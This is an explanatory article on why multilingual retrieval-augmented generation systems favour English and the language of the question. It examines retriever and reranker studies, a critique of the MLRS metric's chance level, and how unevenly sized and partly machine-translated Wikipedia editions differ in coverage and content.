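# Language preference in multilingual retrieval-augmented generation: why systems over-retrieve English and who bears the cost

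## What is multilingual retrieval-augmented generation?

Multilingual retrieval-augmented generation (multilingual RAG) is a method of answering questions in which a system searches texts in several languages and gives the passages it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. The search lets the model use recent or specialised information that it did not learn in training. Searching in several languages matters because many regional facts, cultural details and policies appear only in particular languages (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2026, *All Languages Matter*).

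These systems disproportionately select passages in English and in the language of the question. This may partly reflect language preference, a tendency to rank, use or cite equally useful passages differently because of their language, but it may also partly reflect that more of the useful text is in those languages. The two explanations are hard to tell apart, and the answer depends heavily on how the systems search and how researchers test them.

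### From a Korean question to a Korean answer

Most of the research uses one basic design. In *Retrieval-augmented generation in multilingual settings*, Chirkova, Rau and colleagues (2024) assembled it from publicly available parts as a baseline for others. The Korean question 전 세계에서 누가 가장 많은 피스타치오를 생산하나요 ("who produces the most pistachios in the world") shows how the design works. It comes from *MKQA*, a set of test questions by Longpre, Lu and Daiber (2020), and the reference answer is 이란 (Iran).

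Before it receives any queries, the system splits its collection into passages. Chirkova and colleagues split Wikipedia articles into passages of 100 words and put the article's title at the start of each one. For Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which don't put spaces between words, they used 100 characters instead. Language therefore affects the outcome even at this stage. The Japanese Wikipedia produced 27 million passages and the English one 25 million, largely because 100 characters hold much less text than 100 words. The Korean Wikipedia, which was split by words because Korean uses spaces, produced 1.6 million.

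The retriever then searches the whole collection and returns a first list of 50 candidate passages. Most of these studies use BGE-M3, a model trained for more than 100 languages (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2024, *M3-Embedding*). It represents the question as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and looks for the passages whose embeddings are closest. A passage's language can shift its embedding enough to move it into or out of the 50. If no passage about Iranian pistachios makes the list, later steps can't add one.

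A second model, the reranker, reorders the 50 candidates and keeps 5. The retriever processes the question and each passage separately, so it can prepare millions of passages in advance. The reranker processes the question and each passage together, which gives a more precise measure of relevance but is too slow for a whole collection. The answering model never receives the passage ranked sixth, so even a slight bias towards one language can matter for passages near the cutoff.

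Finally, the answering model reads the question and the five passages and writes the answer, which should be in Korean but often is not. Chirkova and colleagues gave Command-R-35B, a multilingual model, a basic instruction in English to answer briefly. They checked the language only of replies longer than 20 characters. Without passages, 94.2% of these replies to Korean questions were in Korean. The share fell to 54.3% with passages from English Wikipedia and was 99.9% with Korean passages. Even with English passages, a Korean instruction that explicitly asked for Korean raised the share to 100% and the accuracy score from 23.8 to 33.7 out of 100.

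The language of a passage can also affect whether the answer is right. Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *MLAIRE*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct non-English questions with a passage that contained the answer, either in English or in the language of the question. Both versions contained the same information, but with the English one the model answered correctly less often and replied in the wrong language more often.

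*Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems* (Park and Lee, 2025) illustrates two ways a Korean document with the right answer can go unused. The retriever may pass over it in favour of irrelevant documents in English or another well-supported language, or the answering model may receive it but rely on other passages. The basic design has changed little since 2024. In *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) still retrieve 50 passages and keep 5, but they use newer answering models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1.

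### Embeddings and word matching

Training adjusts an embedding model so that texts of similar meaning get similar lists of numbers. Chen and colleagues trained BGE-M3 on 1.2 billion pairs of related texts in 194 languages. Some pairs consisted of a text and its translation, which teaches the model to give a Korean sentence and its English equivalent similar lists of numbers.

Cosine similarity is the usual way to compare two embeddings. It multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the length of each list (the square root of the sum of its squares). The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. BGE-M3 scales all its embeddings to length 1, so the sum of the products is already the cosine.

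Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this made-up example uses two. Say the pistachio question has the embedding (3, 4), which has length 5. An English passage on the world pistachio harvest has (4, 3), also of length 5. Their similarity is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25, or 0.96. A Korean passage about ice cream has (12, −5), of length 13, and its similarity to the question is (36 − 20) / (5×13) = 16/65, about 0.25. The retriever scores the English passage much higher than the Korean one, although the English passage shares no word with the question.

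If we add a Korean translation of the harvest passage, with the embedding (5, 12), its similarity is (15 + 48) / (5×13) = 63/65, or about 0.97, so it ranks just above the English original. The two passages have the same content, so their order depends only on how language affects their embeddings. With different embeddings, the English version could have ranked higher.

BM25, the standard word-matching method, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question rather than by embeddings, and gives rare words more weight. This works well within one language, but BM25 can't match the Korean 피스타치오 to "pistachio" because the two words share no characters. Chen and colleagues searched English Wikipedia with MKQA questions in 25 languages and measured how often the first 100 results included a passage with the answer. For Korean questions, the rate was 27.9% with BM25 and 71.6% with BGE-M3's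 embeddings. The averages over all 25 languages were 39.9% and 75.1%.

BM25 did better for languages written in the Latin alphabet, scoring 56.2% for Dutch compared with 18.9% for Arabic. Names that are spelled the same in Dutch and English probably explain much of that gap.

### One foreign-language collection or a mixed one

The test by Chen and colleagues is an example of cross-lingual retrieval, where the questions are in one language and the whole collection is in another. It can show that a retriever performs worse on Korean questions than on Dutch ones, but not that it prefers English passages, because the collection contains no others.

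Jang and colleagues use "multilingual retrieval" to mean searching a collection that mixes languages. Korean, English and Japanese passages then compete for the same 50 places, and after that for the same 5. This is where language preference can do harm. In such a collection, BM25 almost automatically favors passages in the language of the question. Jang and colleagues built a pool in which every passage exists in 12 languages, and for 98.75% of questions BM25 scored the version in the question's language above all its translations.

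Retrieving from more than one language can improve answers. On Korean MKQA questions, Chirkova and colleagues measured an answer score of 21.5 without retrieval, 32.2 with the English Wikipedia and 31.5 with the Korean one. The score rose to 38.4 with both together and was 38.1 with all 13 languages in their study. Japanese questions, however, did slightly better with the English Wikipedia alone (42.7) than with English and Japanese combined (40.2).

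Studies also differ in which languages they search. Park and Lee, and later Park and colleagues, mostly combined the English Wikipedia with the edition in the question's language, while Wang and colleagues pooled 13 languages. A Korean passage is ranked against a very different mix of passages in these two set-ups, so their shares of English results are not directly comparable.

### High-resource and low-resource languages

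Researchers call a language high-resource if it has a lot of digital text and training data, and low-resource if it has little. English is always high-resource, but there is no agreed cutoff for other languages. Park and Lee sort languages by their share of the text used to train recent language models, giving English as an example of a high-resource language, Spanish as mid-resource and Korean as low-resource. Chen and colleagues call Arabic, Khmer and Hebrew low-resource.

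These labels cover very different situations. Command-R-35B officially supports Korean but not Khmer. In the test against the English Wikipedia, an older retriever, mE5-large, found an answer in its first 100 results for 76.4% of Spanish questions, 68.1% of Korean ones and 28.1% of Khmer ones. By that measure, "low-resource" Korean is much closer to Spanish than to Khmer.

The categories "high-resource" and "low-resource" are loose, which matters when a paper reports only group averages. For example, in *Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Task*, Ranaldi, Haddow and Birch (2025) tested GPT-4o with multilingual retrieval on MKQA and reported averages of 63.7 for high-resource languages and 45.4 for low-resource ones. The size of such a gap depends partly on how the languages are grouped.

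### Where the test questions come from

To build MKQA, Longpre and colleagues took 10,000 English questions from Natural Questions, a set of real queries from Google search users, and hired bilingual translators to translate them into 25 other languages. Five annotators per question searched the web for an answer. An answer counted if at least two of them gave it, and an expert settled the remaining cases. Where possible, the team linked answers to Wikidata, a free database of people, places and things, and took the names in other languages from there. For example, Iran is item Q794, which lists 이란 as the Korean name.

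Every question exists in all 26 languages, so a difference in scores between Korean and German cannot come from one group having asked harder questions, though it can come from the translation. Graders who checked slightly over 1% of the data accepted 99% of the German translations but 92% of those in simplified Chinese. Longpre and colleagues give no figure for Korean. Of the questions, 32.4% have no short answer. The questions were originally in English, which also tilts results towards English sources.

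MKQA supplies answers but no passages. To check whether a retriever found the right text, researchers need gold passages, which a benchmark has marked as containing the answer. These come from *KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020), which ties eleven datasets to a single copy of the English Wikipedia from 1 August 2019, with 5.9 million articles. One of the eleven is Natural Questions, in which each question already had a Wikipedia page attached. Petroni and colleagues located the relevant text in their copy and dropped test items where the match was poor. They then paid crowdworkers to look for more pages with the answer, which raised the average from 1 page per question to 1.57.

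These labels are useful but incomplete. The crowdworkers agreed only weakly with one another (0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and Petroni and colleagues acknowledge that other pages may also contain the answer. Scores based on these labels can therefore leave out good passages that a retriever finds.

MKQA and KILT have 2,827 questions in common, and much of the research on language preference uses this subset. Each question has the same English gold pages, whatever language it is asked in. Park and colleagues follow the links between an article's language editions to find out whether the Korean Wikipedia has a counterpart to a gold page.

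### How researchers score the results

Recall@k is the share of the gold material that appears in the first k results, while Hit@k records only whether any of it appears. If a question has two gold pages and one of them is in the first 50 results, Recall@50 is 0.5 and Hit@50 is 1. The two measures are equal when there is only one gold page. Papers use the names inconsistently. Longpre and colleagues report what they call recall, but it is in effect Hit@k, because they check whether the text of the correct answer appears anywhere in the first k passages, whether or not the passage is gold.

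Neither measure registers the order within the first k results. For that, researchers use nDCG@k (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which gives less credit to a relevant passage the further down it appears:

DCG@k = Σ (2^relᵢ − 1) / log₂(i + 1), summed over ranks i = 1 to k

Here relᵢ is the relevance of the passage at rank i, which in the simplest case is 1 or 0. A relevant passage then adds 1 point to the total in first place, 0.5 in third and 0.33 in seventh. Dividing this total by the total for the best possible ordering gives nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply it by 100. In the 12-language pool of Jang and colleagues, BM25 scores 23.3 for the first 20 results and BGE-M3 scores 88.1. Standard nDCG scores a relevant passage the same way whatever its language. If a Korean passage and its English translation swap places, the score stays the same, so studies of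 language preference need additional measures.

Most of these studies score the final answers by character 3-gram recall, the share of the reference answer's three-letter sequences that also appear in the system's answer. Chirkova and colleagues proposed it because models often spell foreign names differently from the reference. In their example, the reference is the name of the mathematician "sofya kovalevskaya", which contains 13 such sequences: sof, ofy and fya from the first name, and ten from the surname. A model that writes "sofia kovalevskaia" reproduces 9 of them and scores 9/13, or 69.2%, whereas it would score zero if whole words were counted.

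The measure does not help when a correct answer is in a different script from the reference. Chirkova and colleagues read 50 answers each in Chinese, Russian and French. Six of the Chinese answers and five of the Russian ones were correct but had names in English, which match nothing in a Chinese or Russian reference. There were no such cases in French.

Scores are also hard to compare between languages. The median reference answer in the 2,827-question subset is 11 characters long in English and 6 in Korean, so a single wrong character tends to lower the score of a Korean answer more. The answer to the pistachio question, 이란, has only two characters, so it contains no three-character sequence and a scoring program needs a special rule to handle it.

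## How strongly do retrievers and rerankers favour English?

Whether a system retrieves too much English depends on the baseline, and researchers use three. An equal-share baseline gives every language the same number of places in the results. A collection-share baseline gives each language places in proportion to its passages in the collection. A useful-share baseline counts only the passages that help answer the question. This last baseline fits the definition of language preference best, because a preference means treating equally useful passages differently because of their language. It is also the hardest to apply, since someone has to judge which passages are useful in every language.

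Whether a retriever appears to favour English can depend on the baseline. Suppose a collection covers four languages, and English supplies 40% of all passages but 60% of the passages that help with a certain set of questions. A retriever returns ten passages per question, of which four on average are in English. It favours English compared with an equal split between languages, which would give 2.5 English passages. It is neutral compared with English's share of the collection, which would give 4, and it under-retrieves English compared with English's share of the helpful passages, which would give 6.

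### What BGE-M3 retrieves from 13 Wikipedias

Park and Lee published figures that allow this comparison for a real retriever. They searched 13 Wikipedia editions with BGE-M3, using the 2,827-question subset of MKQA, and counted how many of the retrieved passages were in each language. The table shows nine of the 13 languages. The third column, calculated from their figures, is an average over questions in the other 12 languages, to exclude any advantage a language has on its own questions.

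| Language | Share of the collection | Share of results, questions in other languages | Share of results, questions in that language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19.0% | 28.0% | 44.1% |
| Japanese | 20.5% | 3.8% | 22.6% |
| German | 10.6% | 6.8% | 15.1% |
| French | 9.9% | 9.9% | 21.4% |
| Chinese | 8.4% | 2.4% | 23.2% |
| Portuguese | 3.6% | 7.0% | 13.8% |
| Thai | 2.8% | 0.4% | 3.1% |
| Korean | 1.2% | 2.4% | 17.4% |
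| Finnish | 1.1% | 2.4% | 7.9% |

When the question is in another language, English still gets 28.0% of the places, which is 3.6 times an equal share (7.7%) but only 1.5 times its share of the collection. Relative to the amount of text available, BGE-M3 over-retrieves Korean, Finnish and Portuguese more than English, giving each of the three about twice its share of the collection.

Retrieval of Japanese, Thai and Chinese falls furthest below their share of the collection, but the shorter passages used for these languages inflate that share. With longer passages, Japanese would look less neglected and English less favoured.

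The useful-share baseline gives the opposite result for English. Park and colleagues found a gold passage in the English Wikipedia for 73.29% of queries, and for no more than 1.40% in any of the six other editions they list. By comparison, an English share of 28.0% looks too low. But the gold labels started from English pages, so they probably miss useful passages in other languages.

The preference for the language of the question is easier to establish. MKQA asks the same questions in every language, so Korean passages are no more informative when the question is in Korean, but their share of the results rises from 2.4% to 17.4%. Uneven supply of text can't explain a rise that large, although names that match the question's Korean spelling may contribute. When the question is in English, the share of English passages rises much less in relative terms, from 28.0% to 44.1%. Korean questions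 still retrieve more English passages (23.1%) than Korean ones.

### Measuring preference by translating passages

Counting languages does not show whether a given passage would have ranked higher in another language. Park and Lee designed MLRS (MultiLingualRankShift) to test this. For each question and each target language, they:

1. retrieve a ranked list of 50 passages with BGE-M3;
2. translate every passage that is not already in the target language into it, using NLLB-200, an open translation model from Meta;
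3. rank the translated passages against the original question and compare their new ranks with their old ones.

The score for one question is

MLRS = 100 × Σ max(old rank − new rank, 0) / Σ (old rank − 1)

where both sums run over the translated passages. The top of the fraction adds up the places gained, and a passage that falls counts as zero. The bottom is what the total would be if each passage had climbed to first place. Park and Lee average the result over all questions.

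For example, a list of five passages might have three that need translating, at ranks 2, 4 and 5. If they rank 1, 2 and 5 after translation, they have gained 1, 2 and 0 places, or 3 in total. The possible gains were 1, 3 and 4 places, or 8 in total, so the score is 3/8, or 37.5%.

Park and Lee give an example of the effect they were looking for. For a Korean question about when slavery was abolished in the British Caribbean, an English passage with the answer ranked 34th, and its Korean translation ranked 2nd. In a case they report as a failure, the translation model turned an irrelevant Japanese passage about baseball into one phrase repeated over and over. Its rank rose from 31st to 5th, which counted as a gain of 26 places in MLRS.

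The main experiment covered eight languages: English, Korean, Chinese, French, Japanese, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. The second ranking used three embedding models, BGE-M3 and two older, smaller ones from the Sentence-BERT family. Their scores were similar, so the figures below are for BGE-M3.

English questions scored 56.0 when the target language was English and between 33.0 and 36.6 for the other seven languages. Portuguese questions scored 39.2 for Portuguese but 46.6 for English. English scored higher than the question's own language for all seven non-English languages, although for Japanese and Chinese the difference was under 0.3 points and the two older models reversed it. Park and Lee conclude that retrievers prefer high-resource languages and the language of the question, and that they often prefer English even to the question's language.

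### How much of the MLRS score is chance?

MLRS counts gains but leaves out losses, so any reshuffling of the list produces a positive score, even if the reshuffling has nothing to do with language. The calculation below derives the size of this effect from the published formula. Park and Lee do not report this result.

Suppose all n passages are translated and then land in random order. A passage that started at rank i is equally likely to end up in any of the n places. It gains i − 1 places if it lands first, i − 2 if it lands second, and so on, and nothing if it lands at i or below. Its expected gain is therefore

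(1 + 2 + … + (i − 1)) / n = i(i − 1) / (2n)

Summed over all starting ranks from 1 to n, this comes to (n² − 1)/6. The possible gains add up to n(n − 1)/2. Dividing one by the other gives

expected score = 100 × (n + 1) / (3n)

which is 34.0 for a list of 50. The scores of 33.0 for Korean and 33.1 for Chinese on English questions are thus what a random shuffle would produce. They don't indicate a mild preference for those languages. They don't rule one out either, since a retriever that left every passage where it was would score 0, and a mixture of some shuffling and some real preference could also end up near 33.

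The higher scores depend on which passages the second ranking includes. In the worked example, all five passages were ranked again, including the two that needed no translation. But Park and Lee's description of the third step mentions only the translated passages. If those are ranked among themselves, they fill places 1, 2 and 3 of a shorter list. The passages from ranks 2, 4 and 5 then gain 1, 2 and 2 places even if their order does not change, which gives a score of 5/8, or 62.5. The more target-language passages the second ranking leaves out, the more places the others gain without any change in their order.

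The chance level under this reading is also easy to work out. If m of the n passages need translating, and they start out evenly spread through the list, a random order gives

expected score = 100 × [n(n − m) + (m² − 1)/3] / [n(n − 1)]

When m equals n, this is the same as the earlier formula. With n = 50 and the shares of retrieved passages that Park and Lee report, it gives the figures in the last column.

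| Question language | Target language | Results already in the target language | Published MLRS (BGE-M3) | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 44.1% | 56.0 | 55.6 |
| English | Spanish | 9.9% | 36.6 | 37.7 |
| English | Korean | 1.6% | 33.0 | 34.6 |
| Korean | Korean | 17.4% | 41.2 | 40.9 |
| Korean | English | 23.1% | 43.5 | 43.7 |
| Japanese | Japanese | 22.6% | 45.0 | 43.4 |
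| Portuguese | Portuguese | 13.8% | 39.2 | 39.3 |
| Portuguese | English | 28.8% | 46.6 | 46.6 |

All 64 published scores for BGE-M3 are within 1.7 points of the random value, which strongly suggests that only the translated passages were ranked again. If all 50 passages had been ranked again, random order would give about 34 for every pair of languages, and a score of 56 would be good evidence of a preference for English. But to reach 56, nearly every translated passage would have had to move above nearly every passage originally written in English, which seems unlikely given the quality of the translations.

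On this reading, MLRS mostly measures how much of the retrieved list was already in the target language. English scores highest because BGE-M3 retrieved more passages in English than in any other language, which we already knew from counting them. The scores add almost no evidence about whether the same passage would rank higher in English.

The MLRS formula produces a high correlation between a language's average score and its share of the retrieved passages, even when translation has shuffled the passages at random. This weakens the check that Park and Lee offer in support of MLRS, a correlation of 0.986 across 13 languages. Park and colleagues later found a correlation of about 0.99 and took it as a reason to correct the score for uneven text.

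Park and Lee ran a smaller test with better translations from GPT-4o-mini, using 100 questions and only the top 10 passages. They describe the results as consistent with the main experiment, but for Korean questions, Korean now scored higher (47.2) than English (42.6), the reverse of the earlier result. The basic chance level with ten passages is 36.7. Languages other than English and the question's own scored between 34.9 and 40.5, also close to chance.

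### Do other retrievers behave like BGE-M3?

Embedding models differ a great deal. Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit (2025) compared several in *What Drives Cross-Lingual Ranking?*, using collections with nearly the same number of documents in each language. One had about 1,100 Wikipedia documents in each of eight languages, and another about 530 web passages in each of 14. An equal share for each language is therefore almost identical to its share of the collection (12.5% in the first and 7.1% in the second), which removes one source of ambiguity.

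XLM-R, a general language model not trained for search, mostly retrieved documents in the language of the question. Among documents in other languages, it favoured English and, to the researchers' surprise, Vietnamese, and retrieved too few in Chinese and Russian. But XLM-R hardly works as a retriever. On the Wikipedia documents, its first 100 results included the right one for only 1.0% of questions, so the mix of languages it retrieved is weak evidence about systems people would use.

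Two working retrievers gave more informative results. Nomic found the right Wikipedia document for 82.6% of questions and drew on all the languages almost evenly. Multilingual-E5 found it for 48.3% and favoured the language of the question nearly as strongly as BM25 did. In this test the right document was never in the language of the question, so every same-language result was wasted.

Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, illustrate the same problem with multilingual-E5. Their collection, built from a reading test called Belebele, contains every passage in 14 languages, so a perfect list of 14 results would have the correct passage once in each language. For the English query they show, 10 of the top 14 results were in English, so at least nine of them were irrelevant. They picked this single example, but they also tested four models with all 900 queries in several languages. For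 correct passages in languages other than the query's, the table shows the share that appeared in the first 20 results.

| Retriever | English queries | Chinese queries | Vietnamese queries | Hindi queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual-E5 (large) | 80% | 20% | 55% | 48% |
| BGE-M3 | 86% | 81% | 83% | 76% |
| Llama-Nemotron-Embed (1B) | 67% | 57% | 42% | 61% |
| GTE-Qwen2 (1.5B) | 89% | 87% | 63% | 47% |

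BGE-M3 is the most consistent of the four. The others can look fairly even-handed with English queries but do much worse with another language. GTE-Qwen2, for example, has the best score for English and the worst for Hindi. Tests that use only English queries can therefore miss most of the problem.

But a low score in this table could mean either that the retriever favours the language of the query or that it is bad at matching Hindi queries with passages in other languages. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) describes a way to tell these apart, also using collections in which every passage exists in several languages. It takes the top 20 results, removes the correct passages in every language, and counts the languages of the rest. The remaining passages are all irrelevant, so if most of them are in the language of the query, their usefulness can't be the reason.

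Some retrievers mainly reproduce the collection's mix of languages. *Language Bias in Information Retrieval* (2025) compares the first 100 results from BM25 with those from DPR, an embedding-based retriever. BM25 returned results mostly in the query's language. DPR retrieved across languages, and its results reflected the uneven mix of languages in the data. DPR's behaviour is close to neutral by the collection-share baseline but favours whichever language has the most text by the equal-share baseline.

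### What rerankers keep

Reranking can change the language mix again. Wang and colleagues searched Wikipedia in 13 languages with BGE-M3 and counted the languages of the five passages that a reranker kept. With BGE-Reranker-V2-M3, a widely used model, passages in English and the language of the question made up most of the results. The paper gives their combined share as more than 70%, averaged over 13 languages, in its introduction, but as around 60% in its results section.

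The entropy of the language mix, which Wang and colleagues also report, helps to decide between them. It measures how evenly the results are spread over the languages, and it averages 2.03 for this reranker. If two languages hold 60% of the places, the entropy is highest when they share that 60% equally and the other eleven languages share the rest equally. That maximum is 2.05 in natural logarithms, the default in common statistics software. At 70%, the maximum falls to 1.82. If Wang and colleagues used natural logarithms, their entropy figure therefore rules out a share above 70% and allows at most about 60%.

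Even 60% is far more than an equal share for English and the question's language, which would be about 15%, or their share of the collection, which is about 25%. It also appears to be more than they had before reranking. They made up 44.5% of the passages that Park and Lee retrieved with the same model from the same 13 languages. The two teams may have prepared their data slightly differently, but the gap suggests that reranking concentrates the results further in these two languages. That could be a language preference, or the reranker could be correctly moving useful English passages to the top.

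The second reranker, Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B, spread its choices a little more evenly, with an entropy of 2.13. It also did better on PEER, scoring 0.66 to the BGE reranker's 0.59. PEER considers only useful passages. For each question, it tests whether useful passages in different languages receive systematically different ranks, and it averages the p-values across questions. Higher values mean less evidence of a language preference.

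Neither value is evidence of a strong bias. A ranking that ignored language would produce p-values spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of about 0.5, and both rerankers' averages are above that. But because each question has only about seven useful passages in about three languages, the test can detect only large differences.

Qwen3 selected a more even mix of languages than the BGE reranker, but 27% of its five highest-ranked passages were useful, compared with 34% for BGE. Answers from Llama-3.1-8B scored 47.1 with Qwen3's passages and 48.9 with BGE's. A reranker can select a more even mix just because it is worse at recognising relevant text, so an even mix alone does not show that a reranker is good.

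Wang and colleagues' example of the bias is also less clear than they suggest. The question, in English, was who plays the blue lady in the film *The Fifth Element*. The answer is Maïwenn, but the German passage that names her ranked only tenth, and the model gave the wrong actress. They attribute the error to uninformative passages in English, the language of the question, taking the first five places. However, the passages they print are in Spanish, English, Italian, Russian and Chinese, so the reranker ranked the useful passage too low without filling the list with English.

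*LAMAR* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which rerankers order 12 versions of the correct passage, each in a different language. Every language has an equally useful version, so an uneven supply of text can't affect the result. (Jang and colleagues' Language Preference Rate measures much the same thing in retrievers.) A reranker that chose at random would put the version in the query's language first 8.3% of the time. Jina-reranker-v3 did so for 97.7% of Thai queries, 94.0% of Hindi ones and 93.4% of Greek ones, but for only 27.2% of English queries. Qwen3-Reranker-4B, a larger relative of the model that Wang and colleagues tested, did so for 20.9% of English queries and at most 42.0% of queries in any language.

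Both rerankers favour the language of the query to some degree, but neither strongly favours English. When the query was in English and the right passage was available in English, they still ranked a passage in another language first more than 70% of the time.

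## How uneven is the text these systems search?

Most studies of language preference use Wikipedia as the text to be searched, because it is free to copy, covers a wide range of subjects and has 348 active language editions. Volunteers write these editions largely independently, so they differ in size, quality and the facts they contain. Even a retriever with no language preference would therefore return far more passages in some languages than in others.

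### The size of Wikipedia's editions

The table compares eight editions in December 2026. The speaker numbers are rough and include second-language speakers. Estimates for Swahili vary especially widely. Active users are registered accounts that did something on the site in the previous 30 days.

| Edition | Articles | Speakers | Articles per 1,000 speakers | Articles per active user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
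| English | 7,274,229 | 1.5 billion | 4.8 | 29 |
| German | 3,170,005 | 130 million | 24 | 95 |
| Arabic | 1,341,731 | 400 million | 3.4 | 247 |
| Waray | 1,267,104 | 3.6 million | 352 | 19,800 |
| Korean | 776,095 | 80 million | 9.7 | 152 |
| Bengali | 193,830 | 280 million | 0.7 | 111 |
| Swahili | 140,354 | 80 million | 1.8 | 638 |
| Yoruba | 41,392 | 50 million | 0.8 | 600 |

The English Wikipedia has about 9 times as many articles as the Korean one, 38 times as many as the Bengali one and 176 times as many as the Yoruba one. The number of speakers explains little of this. Bengali has about twice as many speakers as German but a sixteenth of the articles. Welsh, with fewer than a million speakers, has 285,000 articles, more than Bengali.

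Article counts can also be misleading. Lsjbot, a program by Sverker Johansson, generated most of the 1.27 million articles in the Wikipedia edition in Waray, a language of the Philippines. The edition in Cebuano, another Philippine language, has 6.1 million articles, second only to English, but just 203 active users. The Egyptian Arabic edition has more articles than the Standard Arabic one (1.63 million to 1.34 million) but far fewer active users (319 to 5,443). When an edition has thousands of articles for each active user, people probably didn't write most of them.

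Many articles are also very short. The Northern Sámi Wikipedia has about 7,900 articles, many of them automated entries on towns around the world. Its articles average about 50 words, so a system that splits text into 100-word passages would get one half-filled passage from a typical article.

The number of passages is a better guide to how much text a system can search than the number of articles. The Arabic Wikipedia has more articles than the Portuguese one, but Park and colleagues list 3.3 million passages for Arabic and 4.7 million for Portuguese. Shorter articles probably account for much of the difference, although Arabic also attaches words such as "and" and "the" to the next word, so 100 Arabic words hold somewhat more text than 100 Portuguese words.

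On well-known subjects, the Wikipedia editions are much more alike. In *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion*, Chen (2026) looked up 150 concepts, including democracy, karma, DNA and several chemical elements, in 20 editions. The English edition had a usable article for 149 of them, the Arabic one for 143, the German one for 139 and the Korean one for 136. Swahili was far behind the rest with 106. An article needed only a 20-word introduction to count as usable. Chen identified each concept through its English article, so the sample could not include subjects that English Wikipedia lacks.

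### Machine-translated articles

Some of the text in small Wikipedia editions is machine translation that nobody has checked. Volunteers who work on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025). When Kenneth Wehr took over the Greenlandic edition about four years earlier, he deleted almost everything in it because he thought the edition could not survive otherwise.

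The volunteers' figures are estimates, but Chen found something similar in an audit of the sampled articles. In the Swahili edition, 41.5% of the audited articles appeared to come from bots or translation tools, the highest share among the 20 editions. The count of 106 usable Swahili articles therefore overstates how much that edition's editors have written themselves.

Newer AI translation also introduces errors. According to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*, some translated articles had swapped sources or unsourced sentences, and others had paragraphs based on unrelated material. Wikipedia editors responded with new policies and restricted several contributors who were paid to translate articles with AI. These errors are a particular problem for question-answering systems because the translated passage looks like independent confirmation of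 the original.

The "doom spiral" in the MIT Technology Review title refers to a feedback loop. Language models learn small languages partly from Wikipedia, because little other text exists online. If much of the Wikipedia text is bad machine translation, the models learn bad Swahili or Greenlandic, and people then use them to produce more bad translations.

Yiddish provides direct evidence for the middle step. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) reports that at least 29.8% of the documents (42,765) in the Yiddish part of mC4 appeared to be machine translations. Google assembled mC4, a collection of web text in 101 languages, to train its mT5 models. Another 21.9% of the Yiddish part was Hebrew mislabeled as Yiddish, which uses the same alphabet. So over half the documents were unsuitable for teaching a model how people write Yiddish. The documents came from the web in general, so the analysis doesn't show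 how much of the damage started on Wikipedia.

A machine-translated article gives a retrieval system more passages in a language but no new facts. If the Swahili article on pistachios is a rough translation of the English one, returning the Swahili passage may help a reader who knows no English, but it gives the answering model no information that the English passage lacked and may introduce mistakes. Counting passages by language doesn't show whether an article was translated this way or researched and written by a Swahili speaker.

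### Different facts about the same subject

Where people do write their own articles, the editions often contain different facts. InfoGap, a method by Samir and colleagues (2024), measures this by splitting two articles on the same subject into single facts. It uses embeddings to find possible matches, and a language model then checks whether a fact appears in both articles. *WikiGap* (2025) uses InfoGap to find facts missing from English articles. It gives an example in which the English and Chinese editions might both describe oolong as a semi-oxidised Chinese tea, while only the English one mentions that US restaurants serve it.

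Samir and colleagues applied InfoGap to about 2,700 biographies of LGBT people in English, French and Russian. According to Chen's summary, they found large gaps in coverage, and the Russian edition included a disproportionate number of facts with negative connotations. A system that relied on Russian passages could therefore portray the same person more negatively, even if every fact it used was true.

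Wikipedia editions can also contradict each other. *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables* (2025) gives the example of the Seven Summits, the highest mountain on each continent. The Chinese, Italian and German articles all list the same seven in a table but give different death rates for climbers. One example is little evidence of how common such conflicts are.

Some facts appear in a local Wikipedia edition but not in the corresponding English article. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, collected such facts from the French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Bengali editions. They went through edits made since January 2020, excluding those by bots, and kept an edit only if it added a fact without removing anything, the fact was still in the current article, and the linked English article did not contain it. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, helped apply these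 rules and then wrote a question about each fact in English and in the original language.

Only about 0.3% of the edits met the conditions, but they produced about 12,000 questions with answers. The 0.3% does not measure how much English Wikipedia is missing, because the rules also excluded routine maintenance and edits that were too short or too long. A fact missing from the linked English article could also be in a different English article. But thousands of facts missing from the linked articles, found in only a sample of the edit history, are enough to show that a system searching only English Wikipedia would miss many answers.

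Editions may also emphasise different things, which is harder to measure. Chen compared the introductions of articles on the same concept by averaging the embeddings of each introduction's sentences and calculating the distance between the averages (1 minus the cosine similarity). But some pairs of languages are far apart whatever the subject. For neutral subjects such as numbers and colours, the average distance was 0.389 between Hindi and Chinese and 0.107 between Persian and Indonesian. Chen therefore subtracted each pair's average distance for neutral subjects from its distance on other subjects.

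After this correction, articles on religion were further apart than the neutral ones (+0.034), and articles on science and technology were closer together (−0.024). Within politics, the editions differed a lot on censorship and little on democracy. Religion differed most and science least with each of three embedding models, but the difference for religion was statistically significant with only one of them. The result is modest and does not show which facts or opinions differ, but it suggests that the language of a passage matters more for a question about clergy than for one about DNA.

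### How often do other editions have a gold page?

These differences affect language preference most directly through gold availability, which is how often a gold passage exists in a given language's part of the collection. Park and colleagues report 73.29% for English and at most 1.40% for six other languages, but the six low figures are probably wrong, or at least don't mean what they seem to. Taken at face value, they would make English Wikipedia about 50 times as likely as the Japanese edition to have a gold page.

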